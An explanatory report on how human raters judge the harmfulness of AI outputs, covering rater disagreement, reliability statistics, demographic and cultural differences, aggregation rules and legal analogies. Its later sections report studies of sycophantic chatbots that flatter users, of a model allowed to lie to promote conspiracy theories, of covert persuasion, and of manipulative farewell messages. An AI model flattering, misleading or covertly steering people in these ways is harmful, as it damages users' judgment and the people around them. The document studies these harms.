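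Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to look for moral language in the comments. Harm scores were higher when a comment contained language about purity, a moral concern with contamination that is closely tied to disgust. The regression coefficient was 0.85, slightly larger than for language about care (0.79) or equality (0.76). This is weak evidence that disgust makes pictures seem more harmful. In a test on 5,000 Reddit posts already labelled by people, only 31% of the posts that GPT-4o marked as being about purity had that label, and it found only 20% of the posts that did. The words in prompts most closely linked to purity comments included "nudity", "naked" and "sexual", so sexual pictures may simply have attracted both purity language and high scores.

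### Harm to me and harm to others

Most raters (79%) gave higher average scores for harm to others than for harm to themselves. The averages below use a scale from 0 to 4, on which most pictures seemed only slightly harmful.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 |
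| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 |

The gap between the two scores was significantly smaller for women than for men. It was also smaller for non-White raters than for White raters, partly because it was so small for Black raters. To check whether women were reacting to pictures of women, Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related pictures, but the difference between men and women hardly changed. Removing 200 pictures about race and nationality also had little effect on the difference between White and non-White raters.

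Groups differed more about harm to themselves than about harm to others. Men and women were 0.21 points apart on harm to themselves but only 0.08 apart on harm to others. A developer who asked only how others would react would miss much of the difference between men's and women's own reactions.

The wording may have raised the scores for other people. The form asked how harmful or offensive "any other people" would find the picture. Some raters may have pictured an average person, and others the most easily upset person they could imagine, who would almost always be more upset than the rater. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whom the raters had in mind.

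The paper also reports that raters were more consistent about harm to themselves than about harm to others, but its agreement scores are 0.568 for self and 0.658 for others, where a higher number means more agreement. Either the statement or the scores must be wrong. The group averages support the scores, since they are closer together for harm to others, but not conclusively, because people within a group can also disagree.

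### Order, fatigue and repeated exposure

Raters' answers also depend on the layout of the form. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 people mark tweets as hateful, offensive, both or neither. They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts, using the same 3,000 tweets and definitions for each.

| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hateful |
|---|---|---|
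| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hateful first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hateful, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hateful | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Putting both questions on one screen produced the fewest labels of either kind. People often settle for a good-enough answer to save effort, and leaving a box unticked is easier than answering no to a separate question. Kern and colleagues suspect that the single-screen layout is the most common in practice because it takes fewer clicks.

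When people went through all their tweets twice, they marked fewer as offensive if they were asked about offensiveness in the second round. Fatigue may be part of the reason, as Kern and colleagues suggest for a related result, since each person had already answered up to 50 questions. Insults may also have bothered people less on a second reading. Or the tweets may have seemed only mildly offensive after a first round spent looking for hatred. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

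Survey researchers have found that wording and order affect answers to opinion questions more than answers to factual ones, so answers about unease may shift even more than these did.

Raters' reactions can weaken or strengthen over weeks or months of work. *HateBuffer* (2025), a study of content moderators, explains that repeated exposure to violent material can dull emotional reactions or make people more responsive to stressful things. *AURA* (2024) found greater sensitivity and hypervigilance in the daily lives of people who do such work. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, people who had witnessed toxic comments aimed at others had 22% lower odds of calling a new comment toxic, while people who had been targets themselves had 48% higher odds. The researchers suggest that desensitization may explain the lower odds. But people reported these experiences after rating the comments, which may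 have affected what they remembered.

Some raters may become harsher and others milder, so a team can't correct for these changes by adding a fixed amount to later scores. It could instead show every rater the same few outputs at the start, middle and end of the work and see how their answers change. Shuffling the outputs separately for each rater would also stop the same ones from always coming last.

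Making the work more bearable can affect the measurements too. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62% of raters said that rating toxic text affected their wellbeing more than similar work without it. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) found that such content reduced the time raters were willing to work, and that mixing in positive material eased some of the strain. But the mixture would need to stay the same from one test to the next, because a mildly unpleasant reply may seem worse after several kind ones. *HateBuffer* tested softening the offensive wording of hate speech before moderators read it. Moderators could still decide whether a softened post breaks a rule, but their feelings about it would not measure their feelings about the original.

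### Asking about feelings and rules separately

Developers have good reasons to keep fixed categories. They need to know whether this month's model is worse than last month's or a new group of raters is simply more squeamish. Röttger and colleagues' experiment showed that detailed guidelines can greatly improve agreement among raters. Written rules also let outsiders see the standard and object to it.

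A list of categories doesn't guarantee comparable scores, however. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, raters could label a toxic comment as an insult, profanity, an identity attack, a threat or sexual harassment. When all five raters considered a comment toxic, they chose exactly the same labels only 0.4% of the time. Scores are also comparable only if the rules behind them stay the same. Jigsaw retrained its model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known set of prompts for testing language models, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The new scores also altered the ranking of 37 language models.

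Feelings are harder to compare over time, but they can reveal harms that nobody has written a rule for. Wang and colleagues want to use raters' comments alongside policy-based evaluation, not to replace it. This seems right, provided that the form doesn't combine the two in a single score. It could ask three questions:

- **I felt:** "How uneasy did this make you feel?" Raters answer from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely), then choose fear, disgust, sadness, confusion or something else.
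- **Others would feel:** "How uneasy would this make an adult who is recovering from alcohol dependence?" The scale is the same, with an option for "I can't tell". The form names a specific group so that raters don't each imagine a different one.
- **This breaks the rule:** "Does this break the rule below?" Raters answer yes, no or unclear, with the full text of the rule and examples in front of them.

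Raters should probably answer the questions on separate screens, starting with how the output made them feel, because a rater who has just decided that an output is permitted may be reluctant to admit that it bothered them. A skip button should let raters say that they stopped because the output was upsetting. The developer should also record the version of the rule and how many outputs the rater had already seen.

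The invented answers below show how the results might differ. The rule for the pictures bans graphic violence, and the rule for the chatbot requires it to refer people in difficulty to professional help. For the pictures, "others" means people who see them without the prompt.

| Output | I felt | Others would feel | Breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping man covered in red paint | 2 | 4 | Unclear |
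| Family portrait with one melted face | 4 | 4 | No |
| Chatbot tells Jane to call a hotline for the second time | 1 | 4 | No |

The portrait and the reply to Jane, the fictional woman in Chandra and colleagues' study who wanted help with her cravings, would both pass a checklist. The extra answers don't prove that either output is harmful. The portrait may only need a better image generator. For the reply to Jane, the rater was only guessing how people in recovery would react, so the developer has a reason to ask them.

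The longer form would take more of raters' time and might tire them sooner. A developer could instead ask trained raters to apply the rule to every reply and ask a separate group to report their feelings about a random sample. This would also keep the rule from influencing the reported feelings, though it would miss upsetting replies outside the sample.

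## Disagreement among raters and how it becomes one score

Raters will disagree even when a form carefully separates feelings from rules, but a developer comparing two models usually needs one verdict on each output. Most projects ask only three to five people about each output, which is too few to show whether a split reflects a real difference of opinion or chance.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a much larger effort at Google. One of its two collections, DICES-350, has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. A group of 123 raters in the United States, from several age and ethnic groups, each judged the chatbot's last reply in every conversation. The researchers then dropped 19 raters whose work looked careless, which left 104.

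Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers counted that rater's overall verdict as unsafe. By this rule, just over 60% of verdicts were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

Under this rule, a rater who ticks "yes" by mistake on 2% of questions would label about 28% of harmless conversations unsafe if each conversation has 16 questions. Even so, the crowd was more lenient than Google's safety experts. The experts disagreed with the majority of raters about 34% of the conversations. Most of these disagreements, covering 30% of all conversations, were cases where the experts thought the reply unsafe and the crowd thought it safe.

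### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often summarise disagreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement they observe with the amount they would expect by chance:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

For labels such as "safe" and "unsafe", observed disagreement is the share of pairs of ratings of the same item that differ. Expected disagreement is the share that would differ if researchers paired all the ratings at random, regardless of item. Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than randomly paired ratings. On a scale from 0 to 4, researchers can also give more weight to a disagreement between 0 and 4 than to one between 3 and 4.

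Suppose two raters label ten replies. They agree that five are safe and three are unsafe, and they split on the other two, so observed disagreement is 0.2. Of their 20 labels, 12 are "safe" and 8 are "unsafe", and random pairs of those labels would differ about 51% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.51, or about 0.60. Now suppose they agree that eight replies are safe and split on the other two. They still agree on 80% of the replies, but 18 of the 20 labels are now "safe", random pairs would differ only 19% of the time, and alpha falls to −0.06. Alpha therefore depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters.

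Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Safety ratings fall far below these thresholds. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports an alpha of 0.24 for DICES-350, 0.27 for the toxicity ratings that Kumar and colleagues collected, and 0.44 for a set of politeness ratings. These three values are only roughly comparable because the tasks used different items and scales.

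An alpha of 0.24 means that raters disagreed only about a quarter less than expected by chance. Given how often DICES raters chose each answer, two people judging the same conversation would disagree about 40% of the time, compared with about 52% for ratings paired at random.

The average of many raters can still be very stable. If one rater's reliability is 0.24, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.61 for the average of five raters and about 0.97 for the average of 104. A second panel of 104 people from the same pool would therefore rank the conversations in much the same order, and it would probably also outvote people with the same minority views.

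### Careless raters and unclear questions

Some disagreement is error. The median DICES rater took two minutes per conversation, and the researchers looked for raters who often finished in less than half that time or gave every conversation the same label. The alpha of 0.24 seems to include the 19 raters they dropped, so agreement among the other 104 was probably somewhat higher.

Screening can also remove honest dissent. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both DICES collections and excluded 31 raters. They flagged raters partly for disagreeing unusually often with everyone else, and checked each flagged rater's answers by hand before excluding anyone. The manual check matters because a careful rater with uncommon views would also be flagged.

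Careful raters may also answer a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted a small set of readable rules to each DICES rater's labels, such as "unsafe if the user makes a false claim and the model changes the subject". They then compared each rater's rules with rules fitted to the experts' labels. The task was to judge the chatbot's last reply, but some raters had judged the whole conversation and marked it unsafe because the user wrote something vile, even when the reply was harmless.

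Other raters had understood the task but objected when the chatbot dodged a hateful remark or asked a friendly follow-up question about it instead of challenging it. The experts accepted such replies. Oesterling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to an unclear policy, which didn't specify whether changing the subject was good enough. Clearer instructions would fix the misunderstanding about which text to judge. To fix the policy, the company has to decide how a chatbot should treat a user's hateful remark, and some raters will still dislike the decision.

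### The same number with different meanings

Two people who are equally disturbed by a picture can rate its harmfulness differently. On a scale from 0 to 4, one might choose 2 because they save 4 for the worst thing they can imagine, while the other chooses 4.

In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences between demographic groups. For each score from 0 to 4, they took the pictures a group had given that score and calculated what share trained raters had called unsafe. If a group uses the scale as its designers intended, that share should rise with each step. They also measured how well each group's scores separated unsafe pictures from safe ones overall.

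The steps of the rating scale were least reliable for Latinx and East Asian groups. Among East Asian raters, for example, a score of 3 was not consistently a stronger sign than a score of 1 that trained raters would object. Yet these groups separated safe pictures from unsafe ones about as well as others did. A developer could therefore reasonably use their ratings to sort pictures into safe and unsafe, but should be wary of assuming that a rise from 1 to 2 means the same for everyone.

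When the researchers used the judgment of the rest of the crowd as the reference instead of the trained raters' labels, the results changed, and Black groups did worst on both measures. They may have used the scale differently or seen harms that the rest of the crowd missed. The method can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only how closely a group's scores track the chosen reference. Mishra and colleagues warn against using it to exclude groups, but they suggest choosing the most responsive raters within every group. This has a similar drawback because it favours the members who agree most with the reference.

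### Differences between groups

Groups of raters can differ widely in how they judge the same conversation. In one DICES conversation, the user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 raters called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. If those rates held more widely, a majority of five Black raters would call the reply unsafe about 84% of the time, compared with about 25% for five White raters.

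*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduced DIVE, a dataset for studying such differences in pictures. It contains ratings of the 1,000 AI-generated pictures by the 637 raters whose written comments Wang and colleagues analysed. The raters came in nearly equal numbers from 30 groups, such as young Latinx men, each combining a gender, one of three generations and one of five ethnicities. Each picture received about 32 ratings. Overall agreement was 0.24, the same as for DICES. Agreement about ordinary pictures would probably be higher, because Rastogi and colleagues favoured pictures that an earlier panel had disagreed about.

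The average differences between groups were small. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher score for harm to themselves than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability for the youngest generation compared with the oldest was 0.503, a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice.

Groups defined by a combination of traits, such as generation and race, were more distinctive than groups defined by one. The researchers divided agreement within each group by that group's agreement with everyone else. This ratio was 1.04 for the youngest generation but about 1.4 for its Black members. If a group's agreement with outsiders were 0.24, a ratio of 1.4 would mean agreement of only about 0.34 within the group, so its members would still disagree a good deal.

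Rastogi and colleagues also simulated what happens when a company hires only five raters per picture. They drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and checked whether the group would flag the picture while the others passed it. They repeated this 100 times and kept the pictures for which this disagreement occurred at least half the time. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters would have passed. In each of the bias, violence and sexual content categories, women flagged 9 to 14 pictures that men would have passed.

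The figures for ethnic groups are less certain than they might seem from 100 repetitions. Each group supplied only about six ratings per picture, so each draw of five uses mostly the same people's ratings. Six other raters from the same group might have flagged different pictures.

Members of a targeted group sometimes rate text about their group as less toxic than outsiders do. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings than Asian raters to content about Asian people.

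Raters' judgments also vary by country. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched more than 1,000 records and found only eight safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and where they came from. They sorted countries into four quadrants using two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to self-expression. One post called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked how long it would take to wise up. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

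In most of the datasets the researchers could analyse this way, roughly 10% of items were probably unsafe in one quadrant's view and safe in the others'. "Probably" meant a chance above 50%, and the share fell to about 3% when the researchers required 70%. They included quadrants with as few as three raters. A company that hires all its raters in one country could miss such items, though the exact number is uncertain.

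### Multilevel models

Comparing group averages can mislead when a few people supply many ratings. The 36,400 verdicts in DICES came from only 104 raters, so they are not independent. If three of the 25 White raters happen to be very lenient, they will lower the White average on every conversation.

Multilevel models deal with this by estimating several influences at once. They treat each rating as the sum of an overall average, the rater's tendency to be strict or lenient, the conversation's tendency to attract harsh ratings, an adjustment for the rater's group, and unexplained variation. If a DIVE rater gives unusually high scores to her 50 pictures, the model's estimate of her strictness depends on how other people scored the same pictures. If she had rated only five, the model would also pull that estimate towards the average, because five ratings are weak evidence. A group difference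 counts only if it stands out from the ordinary variation among individuals.

With such a model, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race or gender on its own, but combinations of the two mattered more. East Asian women's odds of calling a conversation unsafe were a little under half those of White men, whereas South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem. Some groups were very small (only ten raters were Indigenous), so findings about them are tentative.

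The model can show no clear overall effect of race even though Black and White raters differed by 34 points over the lynching tree, because it averages over 1,340 conversations, most of them about other subjects. If a group rates more harshly than others on one subject and more leniently on another, its average can still be close to theirs.

Saakyan and colleagues used multilevel models to estimate how much group membership explains differences in raters' strictness. Adding age, gender and (where available) ethnicity reduced the unexplained variation among raters by about 5% on average. Adding the cultural zone of the rater's country, a finer division than the four quadrants, also reduced it by about 5%. In six of the eight datasets, though not in DIVE, cultural zone improved predictions even after accounting for demographics.

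### Group membership or personal values

If demographics and culture each explain about 5% of the differences in strictness, something else must explain most of them. Taylor Sorensen, a computer scientist, and researchers at Google DeepMind think individual values are a better guide. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra et al., 2025), they trained a language model to predict a person's ratings from different kinds of information about them. Examples of the person's earlier ratings helped most, followed by a "value profile", a short description of the person's values that another model wrote from those ratings. Demographics added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party and ideology mattered.

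On the larger DICES collection, sorting raters into two profiles kept 60% of the useful information about them. One profile described people with a high tolerance for offensive language, and the other described people sensitive to potential harm. This worked better than sorting raters by country (India or the United States). When the researchers used four profiles, each contained a similar mix of demographic groups.

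These results show that people's past ratings predict their future ratings, but it is less clear that values are the reason, because the profiles come from the ratings themselves. Someone who always chooses high numbers or misunderstood the task would also get a sensitive person's profile.

Studies that measured values separately had less success. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were and answered questionnaires about their values, morals and empathy. These measures and demographics together explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. The content of the requests explained 27%. Content linked to psychological harm tended to lower the ratings, while content linked to crime or self-harm raised them, so a general harm score may give too little weight to the harms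 that emotional reactions are supposed to reveal. *Who and What?* (2026) found that the only rater characteristics that consistently predicted toxicity labels were opinions about the particular item, such as whether the rater was fine with seeing it, which are close to being toxicity judgments themselves.

Neither broad demographic groups nor broad values predict an individual's rating well. The best predictor is how that person has reacted to similar material, which a developer can learn only after the person has rated some. A developer can find out people's age, gender and country before anyone starts rating, so these are useful for recruiting a varied panel.

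Raters' demographics matter even when they hardly improve predictions across a whole dataset. Sorensen and colleagues recommend collecting them to check whether a system treats some groups worse than others. Knowing that a rater is Black does little to help a developer predict how that person will rate a reply about vaccines. But if most Black raters object to a reply about lynching, the developer should know it.

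### From five raters to one verdict

Suppose 40% of people find an output unsafe, and a company asks five of them at random and follows the majority. The chance that three object is 23.0%, that four do is 7.7%, and that all five do is 1.0%, so the company will flag the output about 32% of the time. Two teams that each hired five raters from the same pool would reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time, even if every rater were careful and honest.

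Hiring more raters makes the majority verdict more consistent. If two in five people find an output unsafe, a majority of 101 raters would flag it only about 2% of the time, so it would almost always be rated "safe" despite the disagreement.

The difficulty is greater when the objectors have something in common. Suppose one group makes up a fifth of the pool, and 90% of its members find an item unsafe, compared with 20% of everybody else. The pooled rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20%, or 34%. Several common rules give different results:

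| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority of the whole pool | Safe |
| Majority of five random raters | Unsafe 22% of the time |
| Flag if most of any group objects | Unsafe |
| Report the whole distribution | 34% overall: 90% in one group, 20% among the rest |

Majority vote is simple and needs no personal information about raters, but it overrules the same people every time their views differ from the majority's. If a group makes up 20% of the rater pool, a random panel of five has a 33% chance of including none of its members. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in the DICES dataset had objections that the majority's labels would erase, so a model trained on those labels would not learn about them.

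One proposal is to add the minority groups' rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. This catches the item in the example, but it also produces false alarms, which increase with the number of groups. Suppose 20% of every group finds an item unsafe. With five raters per group, each group has about a 6% probability of flagging it by chance. The probability that at least one group does so is about 26% with five groups and about 83% with DIVE's 30. Larger panels would reduce the problem but cost more.

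False alarms can also harm the people the rule is supposed to protect. If any group's objection is enough to remove material, outsiders like those in *ModelCitizens* can block material about Black or LGBTQ+ people that members of those groups think is fine.

The rule also works only if the company has chosen the right groups. If the fifth who object are people who have recently lost a parent, they may be spread evenly across ages, genders and ethnicities. About 34% of each demographic group would then object, and the rule would not flag any group.

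Reporting the whole distribution of ratings avoids losing information, provided the report breaks it down by group. A pooled figure of 34% could mean that about a third of every group objected, or that 90% of one group, making up a fifth of the raters, objected along with 20% of everyone else. Even with the breakdown, someone still has to decide whether the 90% in the smaller group outweighs the 20% among the rest, and has to make that kind of decision for hundreds of outputs. Figures for small groups are also unstable, since in a group of five, one rater changing their mind moves the result by 20 percentage points.

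A developer who keeps the full distribution of ratings can apply either of the other rules later. Nobody can work out who objected from the majority's label alone. It therefore seems best to store every rating, along with whatever the raters have agreed to reveal about themselves, and to publish the rule that turns the ratings into a verdict.

### The reasonable person

When an employee sues over a hostile workplace, American courts consider both the employee's feelings and a wider standard. The Supreme Court ruled in Harris v. Forklift Systems (1993) that the employee must have experienced the workplace as abusive and that a reasonable person would have to find it abusive too. Teresa Harris, a manager at an equipment rental company, had complained about her boss's sexual remarks and his insults about women. The court held that she did not need to prove serious psychological injury.

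A similar test for AI would count an output as harmful only if it distressed the person who received it and a panel thought a reasonable person would also have found it distressing. An unusually sensitive user's distress would not be enough on its own, nor would a panel's judgment if the output had not bothered the user. But the test would miss harms that cause no distress. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the farewell message that kept people chatting longest caused little discomfort, so the test would often not count it as harmful.

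The main objection to the legal test is that the word "reasonable" obscures whose view is the standard. Two years before Harris, a federal appeals court heard the case of Kerry Ellison, a tax agent who had received strange, unwanted love letters from a colleague. A lower court had dismissed her case as trivial. The appeals court disagreed and judged the letters from the viewpoint of a reasonable woman, arguing that a supposedly neutral standard tends to reflect men's views. A woman might worry about what the writer would do next, even if a man with little reason to fear sexual assault might consider the letters merely pathetic.

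Rating panels have the same problem. In the example of the divided pool, a "reasonable person" drawn from the whole pool would probably accept the item, but one drawn from the fifth of raters who mostly object would almost certainly reject it. Calling either answer reasonable makes it look like a fact about the output, when it depends on who was chosen for the panel.

Replacing the reasonable person with a reasonable woman, or a reasonable Black user, assumes that members of a group see things alike, and the DIVE results suggest that they often don't. In Harris, the Supreme Court kept the phrase "reasonable person", and in a 1998 case it added that courts should imagine that person in the plaintiff's position, considering all the circumstances. For a chatbot user, those circumstances might include a recent bereavement or an earlier message in the conversation, which matter more to some replies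 than the user's age or gender.

Courts hear arguments about why conduct was or wasn't abusive, and judges usually have to explain their decisions. When five raters vote, nobody learns their reasons unless the form has room for comments and somebody reads them. If the raters split three to two over a reply to a grieving user, the two who objected may have noticed a problem that the other three would acknowledge if they heard about it.

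## When feelings and harm do not match

Raters can all agree and still be wrong about harm. They may all enjoy a harmful reply or feel uncomfortable with a harmless one. In the table below, "harmful" means causing damage beyond the unpleasant feeling itself.

| | Harmful output | Harmless output |
|---|---|---|
| **People feel uneasy** | A chatbot describes grabbing a departing user by the arm | A picture of a family dinner includes an uncle with seven fingers |
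| **Nobody feels uneasy** | A chatbot tells a user who has wronged a friend that they did nothing wrong | A chatbot converts a recipe from ounces to grams |

The boxes with the uncle and the flattered user contain cases where unease and harm do not match. People report what bothers them, so harmless but unsettling outputs are easy to find, while harmful outputs that feel pleasant go unreported and are harder to count.

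### Flattery and the missing apology

Sycophancy is a well-studied harm that feels good. A sycophantic model tends to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts.

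In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people recount a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had voted that every poster in the sample behaved badly. On average, the models gave a verdict of not at fault in 51% of cases.

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute of this kind and a chatbot's reply that sided with either the poster or the forum, then answered questions as if they were the poster. In another, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how the average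 ratings of people who received sycophantic replies differed from those of the other group.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to make amends | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. The 2026 version covers three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

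Whether the chatbot harmed anyone depends partly on who was right. Reddit users had judged who was right in the imagined disputes. For the real ones, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so part of the difference between them may come from the critical version persuading blameless people to give in. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, which may differ from what they did. Their willingness to make amends fell only a third as much for their own disputes, which are closer to ordinary use, as for the imagined ones.

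Still, a developer who relied on the quality ratings would have picked the chatbot that made people less willing to apologise. Some of the harm also falls on people outside the conversation. If a man decides he owes his sister nothing, she gets no apology, and measuring his feelings during the chat will not capture hers. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

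The imagined disputes are relevant to safety raters, who also read about other people's problems. Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher even though the conflict was not their own. The researchers had asked them to imagine being on the user's side, so raters given different instructions might be more critical. Still, developers can't assume that outsiders will feel uneasy on a user's behalf.

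People can also like a chatbot that misleads them about facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Participants who heard the case for the theory found the model more informative and collaborative than those who heard the case against it, and they reported more trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the effect on their beliefs, but outside an experiment someone would first have to notice the need for correction.

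### Thumbs up for conversations that may mislead

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar harms in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They define people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

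The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In conversations where that potential was high, Claude might confirm an elaborate theory that the government was watching the user, declare the user's partner toxic, or write romantic messages for the user to send word for word.

Claude models also rated the conversations, on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, though this is a lenient test with so few levels. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

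Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average for every kind of distortion.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. Approval was well below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and immediately regretting it. But approval stayed above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

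This contrast comes partly from how the researchers identified the cases. They often recognised distorted actions by expressions of regret, and a user who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs up. They recognised distorted beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from users who are already pleased. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence about the two kinds of harm than they seem.

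Claude also couldn't check users' stories. Some of the partners it called abusive may really have been abusive, in which case the user had good reason to be grateful. Users choose whether to click the buttons, so the opinions of those who do may not match those of other users. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated more careful replies.

The high ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train models. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies by how likely people are to prefer them, on 360 invented prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from a chatbot. Choosing the replies the preference model scored highest barely changed the share that were disempowering, even though Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies.

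### Persuasion without a warning

A chatbot could also push users towards an opinion without telling them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, it covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

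Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that experiments that assign people to persuasive conversations probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone to have one.

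The headline results do not include whether participants noticed the slant. If most did not, persuasion can go unnoticed and still have little effect, but if many did, they may have resisted it. Participants may also have seen little slanted content, since people don't often discuss economic policy while asking for help with a spreadsheet. This chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, and a small average effect can still matter if a popular chatbot instead pushes everyone in the same direction.

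In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, an experiment published in 2026, people who talked with a persuasive chatbot reported little sense of deception. The average rating was 1.78 in the control group and 2.02 among people whom the researchers had told that the chatbot intended to persuade them. This warning reduced persuasion by 6.66 points on a 100-point scale, and 15.5% of the people who received it openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with 7.1% of the control group. A developer who compared only the deception ratings would prefer the version without a warning, even though it persuaded people more.

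Professionals can also misjudge how much an AI has influenced them. *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, an article on the news site Obozrevatel, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 analysts used an AI agent to evaluate an advice programme for farmers. At four points they chose between two defensible methods, and a coin toss decided which one the agent favoured. Analysts chose the agent's method 86% of the time, compared with an expected 50% if it had no influence. Those who initially preferred the other method switched in 60% of cases.

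Afterwards, 52% of the analysts considered the final recommendation more their own than the AI's, yet the agent had influenced them about as much as those who acknowledged its leading role. The researchers had told the agents not to distort the data and to change position if the evidence went against them, so their influence was not necessarily harmful. But the result suggests that feeling you made up your own mind is poor evidence that you did.

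### Grief after an update

People can also suffer when nothing is wrong with any output. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study by Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on manipulative farewells. He and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit communities for ChatGPT and the companion app Replika, written in the 30 days before and after a major update to each.

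In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The update also affected adults outside Italy, some of whom took the change as a romantic rejection. The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic. Both changes were therefore at least partly protective.

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika community and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT community. Users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the Replika posts that expressed this loss, and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that did, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

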